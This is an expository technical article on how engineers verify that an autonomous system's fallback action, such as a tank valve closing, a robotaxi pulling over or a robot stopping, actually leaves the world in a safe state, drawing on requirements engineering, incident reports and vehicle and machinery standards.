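# Verifying that an autonomous system's fallback action leaves the world in a safe state

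## What a fallback action is, and what a software check can show

A fallback action is what an autonomous system does when it cannot or should not continue its normal task. For example, a driverless car might pull over, a drone might land, a plant's control system might close a valve, or a software agent might halt and undo its unfinished work. The aim is a safe state, a condition of the system and its surroundings in which the remaining risk is acceptable for a stated time. Software rarely brings about that state by itself. Instead, it sends a command that is carried out by a handler, which may be a piece of equipment, an outside service or a person.

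Engineers can test a fallback with validity checks and outcome checks. A validity check runs inside the software and tests whether a command is well formed, whether the system has permission to issue it, and whether it is safe according to the system's model of its surroundings. An outcome check observes the world to test whether the intended result occurred. Validity checks are fast and need few computing resources, and some can be proved mathematically, but they can't replace outcome checks because a command can pass all of them and still leave people in danger.

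### From trigger to result

A storage tank is enough to show how. Liquid flows in through one motorised valve. A level switch near the top turns on when liquid reaches it, and a small computer, the controller, reads the switch and can order the valve to open or close. If the tank fills too far, the valve has to close before liquid runs over the rim. The fallback has six steps:

1. The switch turns on and the controller registers a high level.
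2. The controller's program selects an action, here closing the inlet.
3. The controller sends the close command.
4. The handler acts: the motor turns the valve until it seats.
5. The world changes: liquid stops flowing in and the level stops rising.
6. The new condition holds until someone resolves it, say by pumping the tank down and finding out why it overfilled.

The sixth step matters as much as the others, because a valve that shuts and later creeps open only postpones the overflow. The controller's program covers the second and third steps. For the first step it has only an electrical signal, and for the last three it has no information unless someone has fitted more sensors.

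In December 2005, the fallback action at the Buncefield oil depot in England failed at the first step. *Buncefield*, a report by the COMAH Competent Authority, Britain's regulators of major-hazard sites, gives a timeline of the night. At 3:05 a.m., the gauge display for a tank filling with petrol stopped registering the rise, so the three alarms that depended on the gauge could not sound. A separate high-level switch should then have closed the inlet valves automatically, but it needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. The contractor's staff had apparently mistaken the padlock for an anti-tamper device and left it off. By 5:37 petrol was spilling from the roof vents. More than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the vapour exploded, shortly after six, and over 40 people were injured. The switch never triggered the shutdown, so there was no close command for a validity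 check to examine.

### Four claims about one command

When a shutdown starts, people often fail to distinguish four claims: the command was valid, the controller sent it, the valve carried it out, and the world is now safe. Each can be true while the next is false.

The program can confirm that "close inlet" is a valid message, that the controller is allowed to operate the valve, and that closing it fits the stored model of the plant. Even then, the program may crash before the command leaves the controller, or the command may wait in a queue there until the tank has overflowed.

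A command that the software sends may still achieve nothing. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to the hazard analysis method System-Theoretic Process Analysis, distinguishes several ways this can happen. The actuator, the device that turns a signal into movement, may never receive the command. It may receive the command and not respond, or respond without the action reaching the process. On the tank, these would be a broken cable, a burnt-out motor, and a motor that spins a sheared stem while the valve stays open. The handbook rightly lists partial execution separately, because a valve that is nine-tenths shut still fills the tank, but more slowly.

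The valve may also close correctly and still leave the world unsafe. In the handbook's running example, an aircraft's automatic brakes go on after landing, but the aircraft does not slow down because its wheels are hydroplaning on a wet runway. Similarly, the tank's level might keep rising through a recently connected second pipe. Closing the valve might also move the danger elsewhere if a pump at the far end of the pipeline is still running. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, which the Process Safety Leadership Group (PSLG) drew up after Buncefield, recommends that a receiving site be able to stop a transfer by itself, with arrangements that take account of the effects upstream on the pipeline network and refineries.

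A safe outcome also doesn't show that the fallback works. The tank may not have overflowed simply because the supplier ran out of liquid.

Programmers sometimes write control algorithms that assume earlier commands took effect. The *STPA Handbook* warns about this flaw, which matters most where there is no feedback. An automatic brake might withhold a brake command because its stored record shows that the aircraft is already braking. A tank controller that records a valve as "closed" when it sends the close command will not send the command again. If the valve stays open, the control-room screen will show it as closed while liquid pours in. *Developing STPA Scenarios*, a set of course slides by Thomas (2025), analyzes control actions that are "not followed properly" in a separate step from the search for bad commands.

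### What the software needs from the world

The software engineers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out in the 1990s exactly what a correct program contributes to a result in the world, and what it has to borrow. A requirement, R, is a condition on the world that the customer wants to be true. A specification, S, describes the machine's behaviour at its interface with the world. Between them stand the environment assumptions, W, which are statements about the world that hold regardless of how the machine behaves. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, gives the relation, with the letter E where W stands here, as

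S, W ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from S and W alone. If the machine satisfies S and the world is as W describes, the customer gets R.

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) sets three criteria for a requirement to count as a specification. It may mention only events and states that the machine shares with the world, it may constrain only what the machine directly controls, and its conditions may depend only on the past. Their example is a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. "Nobody enters without paying" is a good requirement but fails as a specification, because the computer gets no signal when a visitor enters. The computer also can't make anyone insert a coin, but it can lock the barrier.

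By the same conditions, "the tank never overflows" is not a specification, because the controller receives only one on/off signal and cannot read the level. Even "the valve closes" is not a specification, because the controller controls only an electrical output. The example below shows the three parts for the tank, with some invented figures.

R: from the start of filling until an operator takes over, liquid never rises above the rim, which is 400 cm from the floor.

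S: within 1 second of the switch signal turning on, the controller sends the close command, and it sends no open command until an operator resets it.

W:
- Filling starts with the level below 380 cm, the height of the switch.
- The switch signal turns on within 1 second of liquid reaching 380 cm.
- The valve is fully shut within 20 seconds of the close command, and stays shut until an open command.
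- While the valve is open or closing, the level rises by at most 0.5 cm per second.
- While the valve is shut, the level does not rise.

The valve is shut at most 1 + 1 + 20 = 22 seconds after liquid reaches the switch. In that time the level rises by at most 22 × 0.5 = 11 cm, to 391 cm, and under the last assumption it stays there. R therefore holds, with 9 cm to spare.

If sludge slows the valve so that it takes 45 seconds to close, the level can rise by 47 × 0.5 = 23.5 cm, to 403.5 cm, and the tank can overflow. The controller still satisfies S at every instant, and any proof that it does so remains valid. Jackson describes a lift that depends on its surroundings in the same way. A sensor turns on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below a floor, the machine switches off the motor, and the car coasts another 8 inches, stopping a quarter of an inch low. If the car coasts too far, it stops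 at the wrong height even though the software is correct.

Jackson and Zave treat the turnstile's signals as instantaneous. They add that if the delay between sending and receiving matters, the cable becomes part of the environment, and sending a signal and receiving it are separate events. In the tank example, the 20-second assumption covers the cable as well as the valve.

False assumptions of this kind have killed people. In September 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a crosswind, one side first, on a wet runway. According to slides by Thomas (2018), the landing software required a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing-gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. The wheel brakes were unavailable for four seconds and reverse thrust for nine, by which time the aircraft was 1,525 metres down a 2,800-metre runway. Two people died. The software did what its designers had specified,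 and Airbus afterwards cut the load threshold to 2 tons. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, suggests that the designers may have assumed, perhaps without writing it down, that an aircraft's wheels turn if and only if it is moving on the runway, which is false on standing water.

Van Lamsweerde's remedy is to suppose that each critical assumption is false and search for circumstances that would make it so. His example is a car whose handbrake releases automatically when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the driver then wants to leave. Air conditioning also speeds up the engine, so on a hot day the brake could release when nobody intends to drive. He also requires the specification and the assumptions to be consistent with one another, because any requirement, including a false one, follows from contradictory statements.

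### Proving the choice and leaving the effect

For systems whose decisions are more complex than one switch and one rule, researchers in agent verification work within this limit by separating the agent, which makes high-level decisions, from the control systems that carry them out. They prove properties of the agent's choices and leave the consequences to be assessed with other kinds of evidence.

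The agent in this work is a program with explicit goals, plans and "beliefs". Its beliefs are stored statements about its surroundings, and they may be wrong. A model checker, a tool that explores every possible execution of a program, gives the agent every combination of incoming signals and tests a logical property on each run. If a run breaks the property, the tool returns it as a counterexample. The search is feasible because the agent works with discrete facts, such as whether a threshold has been reached, and seldom with exact sensor readings. For the tank, one could prove that whenever the stored belief is "level high", the agent orders the inlet closed and never orders it open. The proof holds whether or not the switch reports the level correctly, because the checker has tried both cases.

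These researchers stop there for two reasons. No model of the real world is exact, so nobody can be certain what an action will do. They also compare the agent with a human professional, whom we regard as behaving safely if he or she takes account of the available information and competently picks the safest option. They guarantee that the agent never knowingly chooses a dangerous course, though it may still choose one without knowing it.

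In a simulated satellite that had to return to its path after a broken fuel line knocked it off, a failed proof exposed a bug that ordinary testing could easily miss. If a new instruction arrived during the recovery, the agent could try to reach two positions at once. When the researchers allowed for thruster faults that the satellite could not repair, they could still prove that the agent would eventually either believe itself on its path for good or have told ground control about the problem. They also proved that a rescue robot leaves an area only if it believes it has found a survivor or believes the area is empty. By adding the assumptions that the sensors are accurate and the motors work, they can strengthen this result to show that the robot finds the survivor or the area really is empty. These are environment assumptions in Jackson and Zave's sense, and somebody has to establish them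 by other means.

The proof rules out only bad decisions by the controller as a cause of failure. If the tank's level switch sticks, the tank overflows even though the controller made no bad decision. Anyone approving the fallback therefore needs separate evidence about the switch, the valve and the final level. The method also requires beliefs and plans that can be inspected, so it does not carry over directly to a neural network, whose reasons for acting are often opaque.

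### Fail-safe and fail-operational

A system can rely less on the command if its equipment is fail-safe, meaning that it responds to its own failure in a way that causes little or no harm. If a spring closes the tank's valve and electrical power holds it open, a cut cable or a dead controller will shut the inlet. Train air brakes work on the same principle. Air pressure holds them off, so they engage if the brake line splits.

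The spring changes W but does not eliminate it. The argument no longer depends on an intact cable or a live power supply, but it now depends on a spring strong enough to work against the flow and a valve seat free of grit. It still depends on the level switch, and PSLG cautions that such switches can sit idle for long periods and develop hidden faults that "fail to danger".

Fail-safe design requires a harmless passive state, which some systems do not have. An aircraft in flight, for example, cannot safely switch off. Such systems have to be fail-operational, meaning that they keep performing their essential function after a fault, usually because they have spare parts running in parallel. For example, three identical units can compare their outputs so that one faulty unit does no harm. In a common arrangement, a second fault makes the system disconnect itself, and a person or another system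 then has to take over.

Whether turning equipment off is safe depends on what the equipment is for. Closing the tank's inlet prevents a flood, but if the tank supplies cooling water to a machine, the machine will eventually overheat. An electric door lock that opens when power fails lets people escape a fire but also lets burglars in. Pilots landing on an aircraft carrier go to full power at touchdown because, if the aircraft misses the arresting wires, the only safe option is to take off again.

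## Stating the safe state as a condition of the world

Checking whether a fallback worked requires a written definition of success. For a driverless car, the usual definition is that the car has stopped. The car's computer can test this by reading the wheel-speed sensors, but they also show zero when the car has stopped on a level crossing, across the entrance to a fire station or just past a blind bend.

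In Jackson and Zave's terms, a safe state is a requirement, because it is a condition of the world. To make "the car has stopped" such a condition, the writer has to add where the car is, what surrounds it, whom it could harm, how long these conditions must last and who has to act next. An observer must also be able to tell if any of these statements is false. "No part of the car is in a traffic lane" meets this standard because anyone can measure it, whereas two people can look at the same car and disagree about whether it is "in a safe place".

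### Minimal risk condition in SAE J3016

Most people in the car industry take their terms from J3016, a vocabulary for automated driving from the engineering association SAE International. It is best known for its levels of automation. At Level 3 the car drives itself, but a person must take over when prompted. At Level 4 the automated driving system handles the fallback too, as long as the car is within its operational design domain (the roads, weather and other conditions that its designers built it for). Level 5 has no such limits.

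When a trip cannot or should not go on, the vehicle should reach a minimal risk condition. An early definition in the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's industry paper *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) describes this as a condition to which a user or the driving system may bring the vehicle after the fallback "in order to reduce the risk of a crash". The 2021 edition of J3016, issued jointly by SAE and ISO, added that the condition is "stable" and "stopped".

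The definition requires only a reduction in risk, not the lowest possible risk that the name suggests, and it gives no baseline for that reduction. A car that stops in the middle lane of a motorway is probably safer than one that keeps driving at 110 km/h with failed sensors, so it arguably qualifies, even though few people would call its position safe. The definition also covers only crashes. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, extends it to "a collision or other loss", which could include a passenger falling ill in an overheated cabin. BSI adds that the right form of the condition depends heavily on where the vehicle operates.

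A critique from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) shows that this looseness undermines the levels. According to J3016, the characteristics of the minimal risk condition vary with the failure, the operational design domain and the circumstances at the time. If this means the condition is whatever state the driving system can still reach, a system that can only brake in its lane reaches it every time. Reaching it without human help defines Level 4, so any system that reliably stops would be Level 4, and Level 3 would disappear.

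As a remedy, it proposes splitting the term in two. The *attainable* condition is the best state that the driving system can reach, given its own faults, the rest of the vehicle and the road. The *expected* condition is the state it should reach given only the rest of the vehicle and the road, regardless of its own faults. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver could get the car to the shoulder, so a stop in the lane meets both definitions. The same is true if a blizzard blocks a narrow road. But if a deer destroys the car's sensors and the system can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear, stopping in the lane is only the attainable condition. The expected condition is still a stop on the shoulder, which the system has failed to reach.

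By the same reasoning, the car should at minimum stop outside active traffic lanes unless the road or the non-automated part of the vehicle prevents it. A manufacturer can't lower this standard by leaving out a backup power supply. But it is hard to decide where the driving system ends and the rest of the vehicle begins. A brake actuator, for example, could belong to either, especially in a car built from the start to drive itself. J3016 already relies on some such boundary, though, because it treats a vehicle's emergency stop after the driving system has failed completely as a separate function, the "failure mitigation strategy".

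The expected condition is more useful than the attainable condition to someone writing a specification. The attainable condition describes what happened to a damaged car, but it can't serve as a pass mark because every fault lowers it.

### Manoeuvre types in ISO 23793-1

J3016 does not specify how the car comes to a stop. ISO 23793-1:2024, *Intelligent transport systems*, covers the minimal risk manoeuvre, which is the driving that leads to a minimal risk condition. It applies to light vehicles at Levels 3 to 5 and divides the manoeuvres into stops in a traffic lane and stops on the road shoulder.

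The standard sets detailed requirements for the two simplest types. In Type 1, the straight stop, the car brakes on a straight course. In Type 2, the in-lane stop, the car also steers, so it can stay in its lane on a bend. The requirements for both types cover speed, detection, acceleration, lateral control and where the car ends up. Type 3, the road-shoulder stop, will have its own part of ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* series. That part is still a committee draft.

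The manoeuvre has to stop the car in the "safest achievable way", which is seldom a sudden hard stop. The car may break traffic rules to reduce the risk, for instance by stopping in a lane where stopping is illegal. Once the manoeuvre has begun, the driving system can't return to normal by itself. The standard also defines "standstill management", the actions that keep the car in its minimal risk condition after it stops. This corresponds to the last step in the tank example, where a valve has to stay shut after closing.

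"Safest achievable" raises the problem of the deer strike again, because what a car can achieve depends on what still works. A type 1 stop in a busy lane may satisfy the standard yet leave people in considerable danger. ISO also excluded how the system detects its own failures and how it decides to start the manoeuvre, stating that the industry has no general agreement on how to classify the many possible triggers. A car can therefore pass the standard's tests but begin its stop too late on a real road.

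### "Mitigated risk condition" in the 2026 UN rules

In June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems and a matching global technical regulation under a separate treaty. These rules use the term "mitigated risk condition".

The UN experts had already debated the name in 2020, when they chose "minimal" risk manoeuvre over "minimum", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *FRAV status report* (2020), an entry in an online archive of the drafting papers. They preferred "minimal" because the manoeuvre responds to road conditions and the best solutions available, whereas "minimum" would presumably have implied a fixed lowest value. By spring 2026 they had switched to "mitigated". A paper of 12 May, listed as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one annex with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition",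 and a second GlobalAutoRegs *ADS* entry lists the same change for the twin regulation. Neither entry gives a reason, but "mitigated" does fit the older definitions, which required the risk to be reduced.

The regulation sets out when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it must get there or what the end state must be. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal to fill part of this gap, under which the vehicle should come to a full stop with the parking brake on, perhaps with its hazard lights flashing. It could stop in its lane, on the shoulder, in the nearest parking space or after leaving the motorway. An inspector could check the brake and the lights, but the list of stopping places excludes very little.

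The drafters deliberately left other questions open. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they removed an explanatory paragraph because they had not fully explored how fallbacks would differ between two classes of vehicle. In *ADS* (2026), a paper on the draft's reporting duties, SAE pointed out that the regulation does not define an "unsafe stop location". A manufacturer would have to report a vehicle that failed to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needed to, but not one that reached it in an unsafe place. On that reading, a robotaxi that stopped on a level crossing would have completed its fallback.

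Regulation No. 185 is not yet binding and can't count as adopted before late January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified treaty members that it had received the draft regulation on 28 July, and they have six months to object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported in June that the rules would enter into force in about a month. The guidance document may follow in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). Until then, and probably afterwards, manufacturers will have to supply most of the description of a safe stop.

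### How often, how risky and for how long

A stop may reduce risk but still leave too much of it. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, make this point about the minimal risk condition, which is the least risky state available at the time but may not be an acceptable one. Defining an acceptable state requires a measurable quantity and a threshold for it.

In *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems*, Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021) proposed three measures of whether a minimal risk condition is acceptable. As Kröger and Brettin summarise them, these are how often vehicles carry out the manoeuvre, how risky the resulting position is and how quickly someone resolves it. Gyllenhammar and colleagues also argue for a hierarchy of conditions, because a car with one failed camera can reach better places than a car with no steering.

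One simple way to combine the three factors is to multiply them. In an invented example, cars in fleet A stop in a traffic lane once every 10,000 hours of driving. Each minute in the lane carries a 0.0001 chance of a collision, and help arrives after 10 minutes on average. That is 0.001 collisions per stop, or 0.1 per million hours of driving. Cars in fleet B always reach the shoulder, where the chance is 0.00001 a minute, but they stop once every 100 hours and wait an hour for help. That is 0.0006 collisions per stop, or 6 per million hours. Fleet B therefore has 60 times as many collisions while stopped per hour of driving, even though it stops in safer places.

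An inspector who looked only at the parked cars would prefer fleet B. The calculation shows why the safe state cannot be defined by stopping position alone, and it also makes staffing part of that state. If the company running fleet A halves its recovery crews and the average wait doubles, the risk from its stops also doubles, even though the cars are unchanged.

However, an average can hide a very dangerous stop. Fleet A's figures could include one car in a thousand that halts on a railway line. The product of the three factors is therefore useful for judging a design or a fleet, but each stop also needs its own limits.

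Kröger and Brettin also suggest that perhaps a car should not drive on a stretch of road where a fallback would end in an unacceptable position, even if it can handle the road well while everything works. A long tunnel with no shoulder might be an example. The definition of a safe stop would then limit where the service may operate.

### When a better place is worth reaching

Time also affects which stop is better. Suppose that a car has a fault on a motorway and can either stay in its lane or creep across to the shoulder. The figures are again invented:

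- Staying in the lane carries a collision risk of 0.0001 a minute.
- Moving to the shoulder carries a risk of 0.001 once, for the manoeuvre, and then 0.00001 a minute.

After *t* minutes, the total risk is 0.0001*t* in the lane and 0.001 + 0.00001*t* on the shoulder. Setting the two equal gives

0.00009*t* = 0.001, so *t* ≈ 11.1 minutes.

If help comes in 5 minutes, staying put is safer, with a risk of 0.0005 compared with 0.00105 for the shoulder. If help takes half an hour, the shoulder is safer, with a risk of 0.0013 compared with 0.003 for staying put. The safer place to stop therefore depends on how fast help comes, which the car's sensors cannot measure.

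Usually nobody knows exactly when help will come. Both totals grow linearly with the wait, so the average wait is enough to compare them. If there is an 80% chance that help takes 5 minutes and a 20% chance that it takes an hour, the most likely wait is well under the break-even point, but the average is 16 minutes, which is above it. The shoulder is therefore the better choice, and a designer who planned for the most likely wait would choose wrongly.

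The answer also depends on the other figures. If damaged sensors make the move ten times riskier, at 0.01, the break-even time rises to about 111 minutes and the car should nearly always stay in the lane. If darkness and a bend raise the risk in the lane to 0.0005 a minute, the break-even time falls to about 2 minutes. The calculation counts every collision as equally bad, although a lorry hitting a stationary car at full speed is likely to do more harm than a scrape during a slow lane change. Weighting collisions by severity would probably favour moving to the shoulder.

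The rates do not stay constant in practice. Kröger and Brettin warn that a shoulder stop may not remain safe as traffic changes, and they advise ending it as soon as possible. Moving a car that has been standing for a while can also confuse drivers who expect it to stay still, so the initial risk of moving may be higher later than it was at the start.

### A specification for a stopped robotaxi

Adding a time limit and a risk limit can turn the vague statement that the robotaxi has stopped into a full specification. The one below is for a driverless robotaxi that may be carrying passengers on city streets with a 50 km/h limit. All the figures are invented, and a real operator would have to justify each one.

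The specification sets a limit of 30 minutes, starting when the car first comes to rest after a fallback. Within that time, either a recovery worker must take charge of the car or the car must leave under the rule on moving off.

| Part | What must be true until the clock stops | A stop that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Place | No part of the car is in a traffic lane, cycle lane, tram track, crossing or emergency entrance. The car moves less than 10 cm. | The rear bumper sticks out into a cycle lane. |
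| Surroundings | Approaching drivers can see the car from at least 60 metres away. At least 3.5 metres of road stays open beside it. There is no fire, smoke or rising water within 10 metres. | The car stands just past a blind bend. |
| People | Nobody is under the car or trapped by it. Passengers can open a door from inside and step onto a pavement. The cabin stays between 10 and 30 °C while anyone is in it. | A lamp post blocks the only door on the pavement side. |
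| Duration | The parking brake, hazard lights and door releases work for the full 30 minutes, even if the main battery fails. | The lights go out after 20 minutes. |
| Next action | Within 2 minutes, a named remote operator accepts responsibility for the stop and speaks to any passengers. Within 30 minutes, a recovery worker reaches the car. | The alert goes to an operator whose shift has ended. |
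| Moving off | The car stays put until the operator or the car's own checks confirm that the cause of the stop has gone. | The car restarts because a faulty sensor briefly recovers. |
| Remaining risk | The chance that another road user hits the car before the clock stops is at most 0.0003. | The operator uses a kerb where passing lorries often clip parked cars. |

If either deadline in the "next action" row passes, the operator's duty manager has to call the police to protect the car. Without this rule, nobody would have to act once the 30 minutes were over, and a car that had been safe for half an hour could end up abandoned.

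The 60 metres comes from a stopping distance. At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 metres a second. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels about 21 metres before braking, and then needs about 28 metres more to stop on a wet road with a deceleration of 3.5 m/s². The total is roughly 49 metres, and the rest is margin. The figure would be too small on a faster road, so the specification states the speed limit it applies to.

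The rule on moving off follows existing law. Kröger and Brettin report that under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), a fully automated vehicle may leave its minimal risk condition only after its self-checks or a human operator confirm that the cause is gone. They add that ISO 23793-1 is stricter and always requires human interaction before the vehicle resumes. They found no detailed rules for a car whose fault persists and which must leave the road some other way. In that case, the specification sends a recovery worker, whatever the cause.

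Every row describes the world, so the car's software can't satisfy the specification by consulting its own records. To check the rule about traffic lanes, for example, the software compares the car's estimated position with the lane edges on a stored map. If the estimate can be wrong by 40 cm, the car may be 20 cm inside the lane when the software calculates a gap of 20 cm. The software would need to aim for a gap of more than 40 cm, and the engineers would need to record the 40 cm error bound as an environment assumption. They would also need to record the assumption that the map is up to date, since a council can paint a new cycle lane overnight.

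Someone beside the car with a tape measure and a watch could check most of the table, but not the risk limit, because a probability of 0.0003 can't be observed from one car. The limit comes from the shoulder rate in the earlier example, 0.00001 a minute for 30 minutes, and only records from many stops could confirm it. An operator would need about 10,000 independent stops without a collision to be 95% confident that the true probability was no higher. A small fleet might take years to make that many stops, so at first the operator would have to rely on traffic data and models.

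The same risk limit applies when the car can't reach the kerb. If stopping in a traffic lane carries a risk of 0.0001 a minute, the car reaches the limit of 0.0003 after 3 minutes. A specification for an in-lane stop could therefore drop the rule about lanes, but it would need a much shorter time limit, which an operator whose crews take 20 minutes could not meet. For that operator, stopping in the lane may still be the best action left, but it does not achieve a safe state by this standard. Recording it as safe would hide the cases that most need improvement.

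Timing starts only when the car stops, so the table leaves out the danger of the stopping manoeuvre. A robotaxi that forced a cyclist off the road before stopping in a safe place would still pass. The manoeuvre needs its own requirement, just as it had its own term in the break-even calculation.

### Can anyone list everything that makes a place unsafe?

A sceptic can object that no such specification will ever be complete. The table doesn't mention dry grass under a hot exhaust, a hostile crowd, a crane working overhead or a passenger who runs out of insulin, and adding these would only prompt more examples. Kröger and Brettin had the same difficulty when they collected nearly 30 reasons why a car might need to stop, and they included a category for combinations of events "beyond imagination". If a place can be dangerous in endless ways, a car can satisfy every written condition and still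 leave someone in danger.

The objection is correct about causes, and the best reply is to list harms instead, which are far fewer. *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Skoglund and colleagues, 2020) proposes this approach for automated driving in general. A developer first defines classes of consequence, such as minor injury and death, and sets the highest acceptable frequency for each. The developer then defines types of incident and gives each a share of the permitted frequency. Road situations are too numerous to list, but incident types can be broad enough to cover every possible incident, so the developer can show that the list is complete.

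For the stopped robotaxi, two yes-or-no questions produce such a list. The first is whether the harm came from a collision with the car. If it did, the second is whether the car was standing still when something hit it, or moved and hit something. If it did not, the second is whether the person harmed was in or beside the car, or somewhere else, like a patient whose ambulance could not get past. Every injury connected with the stop falls into one of these four groups, including injuries from causes nobody has thought of.

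The time limit reduces the work within each group. A stop of at most 30 minutes needs a plan for a fire, but not for feeding passengers or for the battery running flat over a weekend. Without a limit, the writer would have to consider nightfall, frost, roadworks and anything else that might happen near a parked car.

The reply answers only part of the sceptic's objection. A complete list of harms includes whatever harm an unexpected cause leads to, but the operator still has to estimate how often such causes occur. The estimate will leave out an unknown cause until that cause hurts someone or nearly does. Van Lamsweerde's method of supposing each assumption false can uncover some of these causes earlier, but only if somebody has written the assumption down.

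Conditions on the world catch some dangers that nobody anticipated. If a water main bursts under the road and the ground starts to give way, the robotaxi will fail the condition against moving more than 10 cm, even though nobody wrote a rule about water mains. But if a works crew has ruptured a gas pipe, every condition in the table may remain true until the gas ignites.

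## Choosing the right fallback for the situation

The fallback action needed to reach a written safe state depends on the machine and what it is doing at the time. Cutting the power stops a conveyor belt safely, but it makes a hovering drone fall. Most autonomous systems therefore need several fallbacks and a rule for choosing among them. Even a sensible rule can lead to a harmful action if the software has wrong information about the situation.

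### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories that differ in when the machine loses power. This difference is important if the machine is holding something up.

| Category | What happens | An arm holding a load | A walking two-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once. | The arm may swerve as it brakes. A gripper that needs power drops the load. | It falls. |
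| 1 | The machine brakes under control, then power goes off. | The arm stops smoothly, but a powered gripper still lets go at the end. | It stops upright, then falls unless it has sat down first. |
| 2 | The machine brakes under control and power stays on. | The arm and gripper hold the load while power lasts. | It stands while its power, sensors and balancing software work. |

The arm swerves in a category 0 stop because each joint brakes as fast as it can, as *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) explains. The arm can therefore leave a clear path. Some robots offer a version of category 1 in which the arm must stay on its planned path while braking.

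Different parts of a robot may need different fallbacks. *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (2023) describes a remotely controlled robot with two emergency stops. The first, a wireless software stop, keeps the arms in position under motor power but cuts power to the base so that people can push the robot away. The second cuts battery power, and mechanical brakes lock the arm joints. The power cut also shuts down the sensors and the control computer, so the robot can no longer report whether it has reached a safe state.

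Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, examined the walking case at Siemens. They put a small humanoid robot in a work cell of about 3 by 1.5 metres, with a light curtain across the open side to detect anyone entering. In an ordinary cell, the safety controller would open a pair of switches to cut the power. They left the switches out and had the robot's own balancing software bring it to a standstill.

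A very abrupt halt can upset a two-legged robot's balance by more than its software can correct, causing the fall it was meant to prevent. How quickly the robot can stop also depends on where it is in its step. With both feet on the ground it can stop quickly, but with one foot in the air it must first put that foot down in the right place. The mechanical stop took between 0.3 and 1 second, and Ding and colleagues put the worst case for the whole chain at about 1.1 seconds. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 metres a second, the speed the relevant standard assumes, covers nearly 1.8 metres.

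They also cut the robot's communications in four ways, three times each, and it came to a balanced standstill every time. Twelve successes are encouraging but weak evidence, since a stop that fails one time in five would still pass all twelve trials about 7% of the time.

Ding and colleagues tentatively compare this stop to category 1. Category 2 seems a better fit, because the robot needs power for as long as it stands. This makes its safe state fragile, since a standing humanoid falls if its balancing software crashes a minute after the stop, whereas a conveyor belt stays stopped without electricity or computation.

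The load may also be a person. *ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, gives the example of a care robot that loses its authorisation while moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair. Stopping halfway may injure the patient. Under the proposal, the robot has a set time to hand over the task. If it doesn't hand over in that time, it makes a category 1 or 2 stop, depending on the task and the surroundings. But *ARC-2* also says a breach of a hard safety limit may require an immediate category 0 stop regardless of the task. If the robot is holding a patient, that stop could also cause an injury.

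According to *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics research (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), IEC 60204-1 generally requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1, but allows exceptions where keeping the power on prevents a further hazard and the machine monitors its own standstill. A designer whose robot carries heavy objects or walks on two legs will probably need to argue for such an exception.

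### Ordered lists of fallbacks

Engineers often arrange several fallbacks in an ordered list, sometimes called a ladder. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, give a clear example. Their software generates 8 or 16 candidate movements at a time, and a learned model ranks them by likely progress and risk. A fixed set of rules, the shield, then rejects any movement that would break a limit, for instance by hitting a mapped obstacle or leaving too little room to brake. If the shield rejects every candidate, the robot turns to four fallbacks:

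1. **Stop.** The robot carries out a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance for every state in its operating range.
2. **Recover.** It backs up to the last state in which the shield accepted at least one movement.
3. **Replan.** The software generates more candidates, with more variety and a shorter time horizon, and the shield checks them.
4. **Escalate.** The robot asks a person to take over by remote control and saves its recordings for later analysis.

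The robot is supposed to try these in order until one succeeds. If "succeeds" means the robot is standing still, the first step always succeeds and the other three are never needed. The list makes more sense if the first step is meant to make the robot safe and the other three are meant to get it working again. Gao and colleagues distinguish between removing an immediate hazard, restoring the conditions for a task and resuming the task, and achieving one does not guarantee the next.

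The later steps can also be dangerous. The space behind the robot was free when it came through, but someone may have stepped into it since, so the robot needs to check it again before backing up.

Zhong and colleagues describe the safe stop as "always available", assuming that the shield's model of the robot is cautious enough for the real robot and that the space the sensors report as free is free, to within their specified confidence. The claim therefore doesn't cover loads missing from the model, sensor blind spots or obstacles that change shape.

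An invented example shows how much depends on it. A 60 kg wheeled robot moves at 1.5 m/s, and its brakes provide a constant force of 180 newtons. It slows at 180 / 60 = 3 m/s² and stops in

1.5² / (2 × 3) = 0.375 metres.

If the nearest obstacle is 0.5 metres away, the shield accepts the movement. Now suppose that someone has put a 60 kg crate on the robot without entering the extra load in the software. The same brakes now slow the robot at only 1.5 m/s², so it needs 0.75 metres to stop and hits the obstacle. The stop was available in that the robot could start it, but the robot could not complete it in time.

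The assumption is also most likely to fail when the robot needs to stop. An unexpected load or a blocked sensor may be what put the robot in trouble, and it then undermines the fallback too. Proofs that a stop remains available, the subject of the next section, must account for this dependence.

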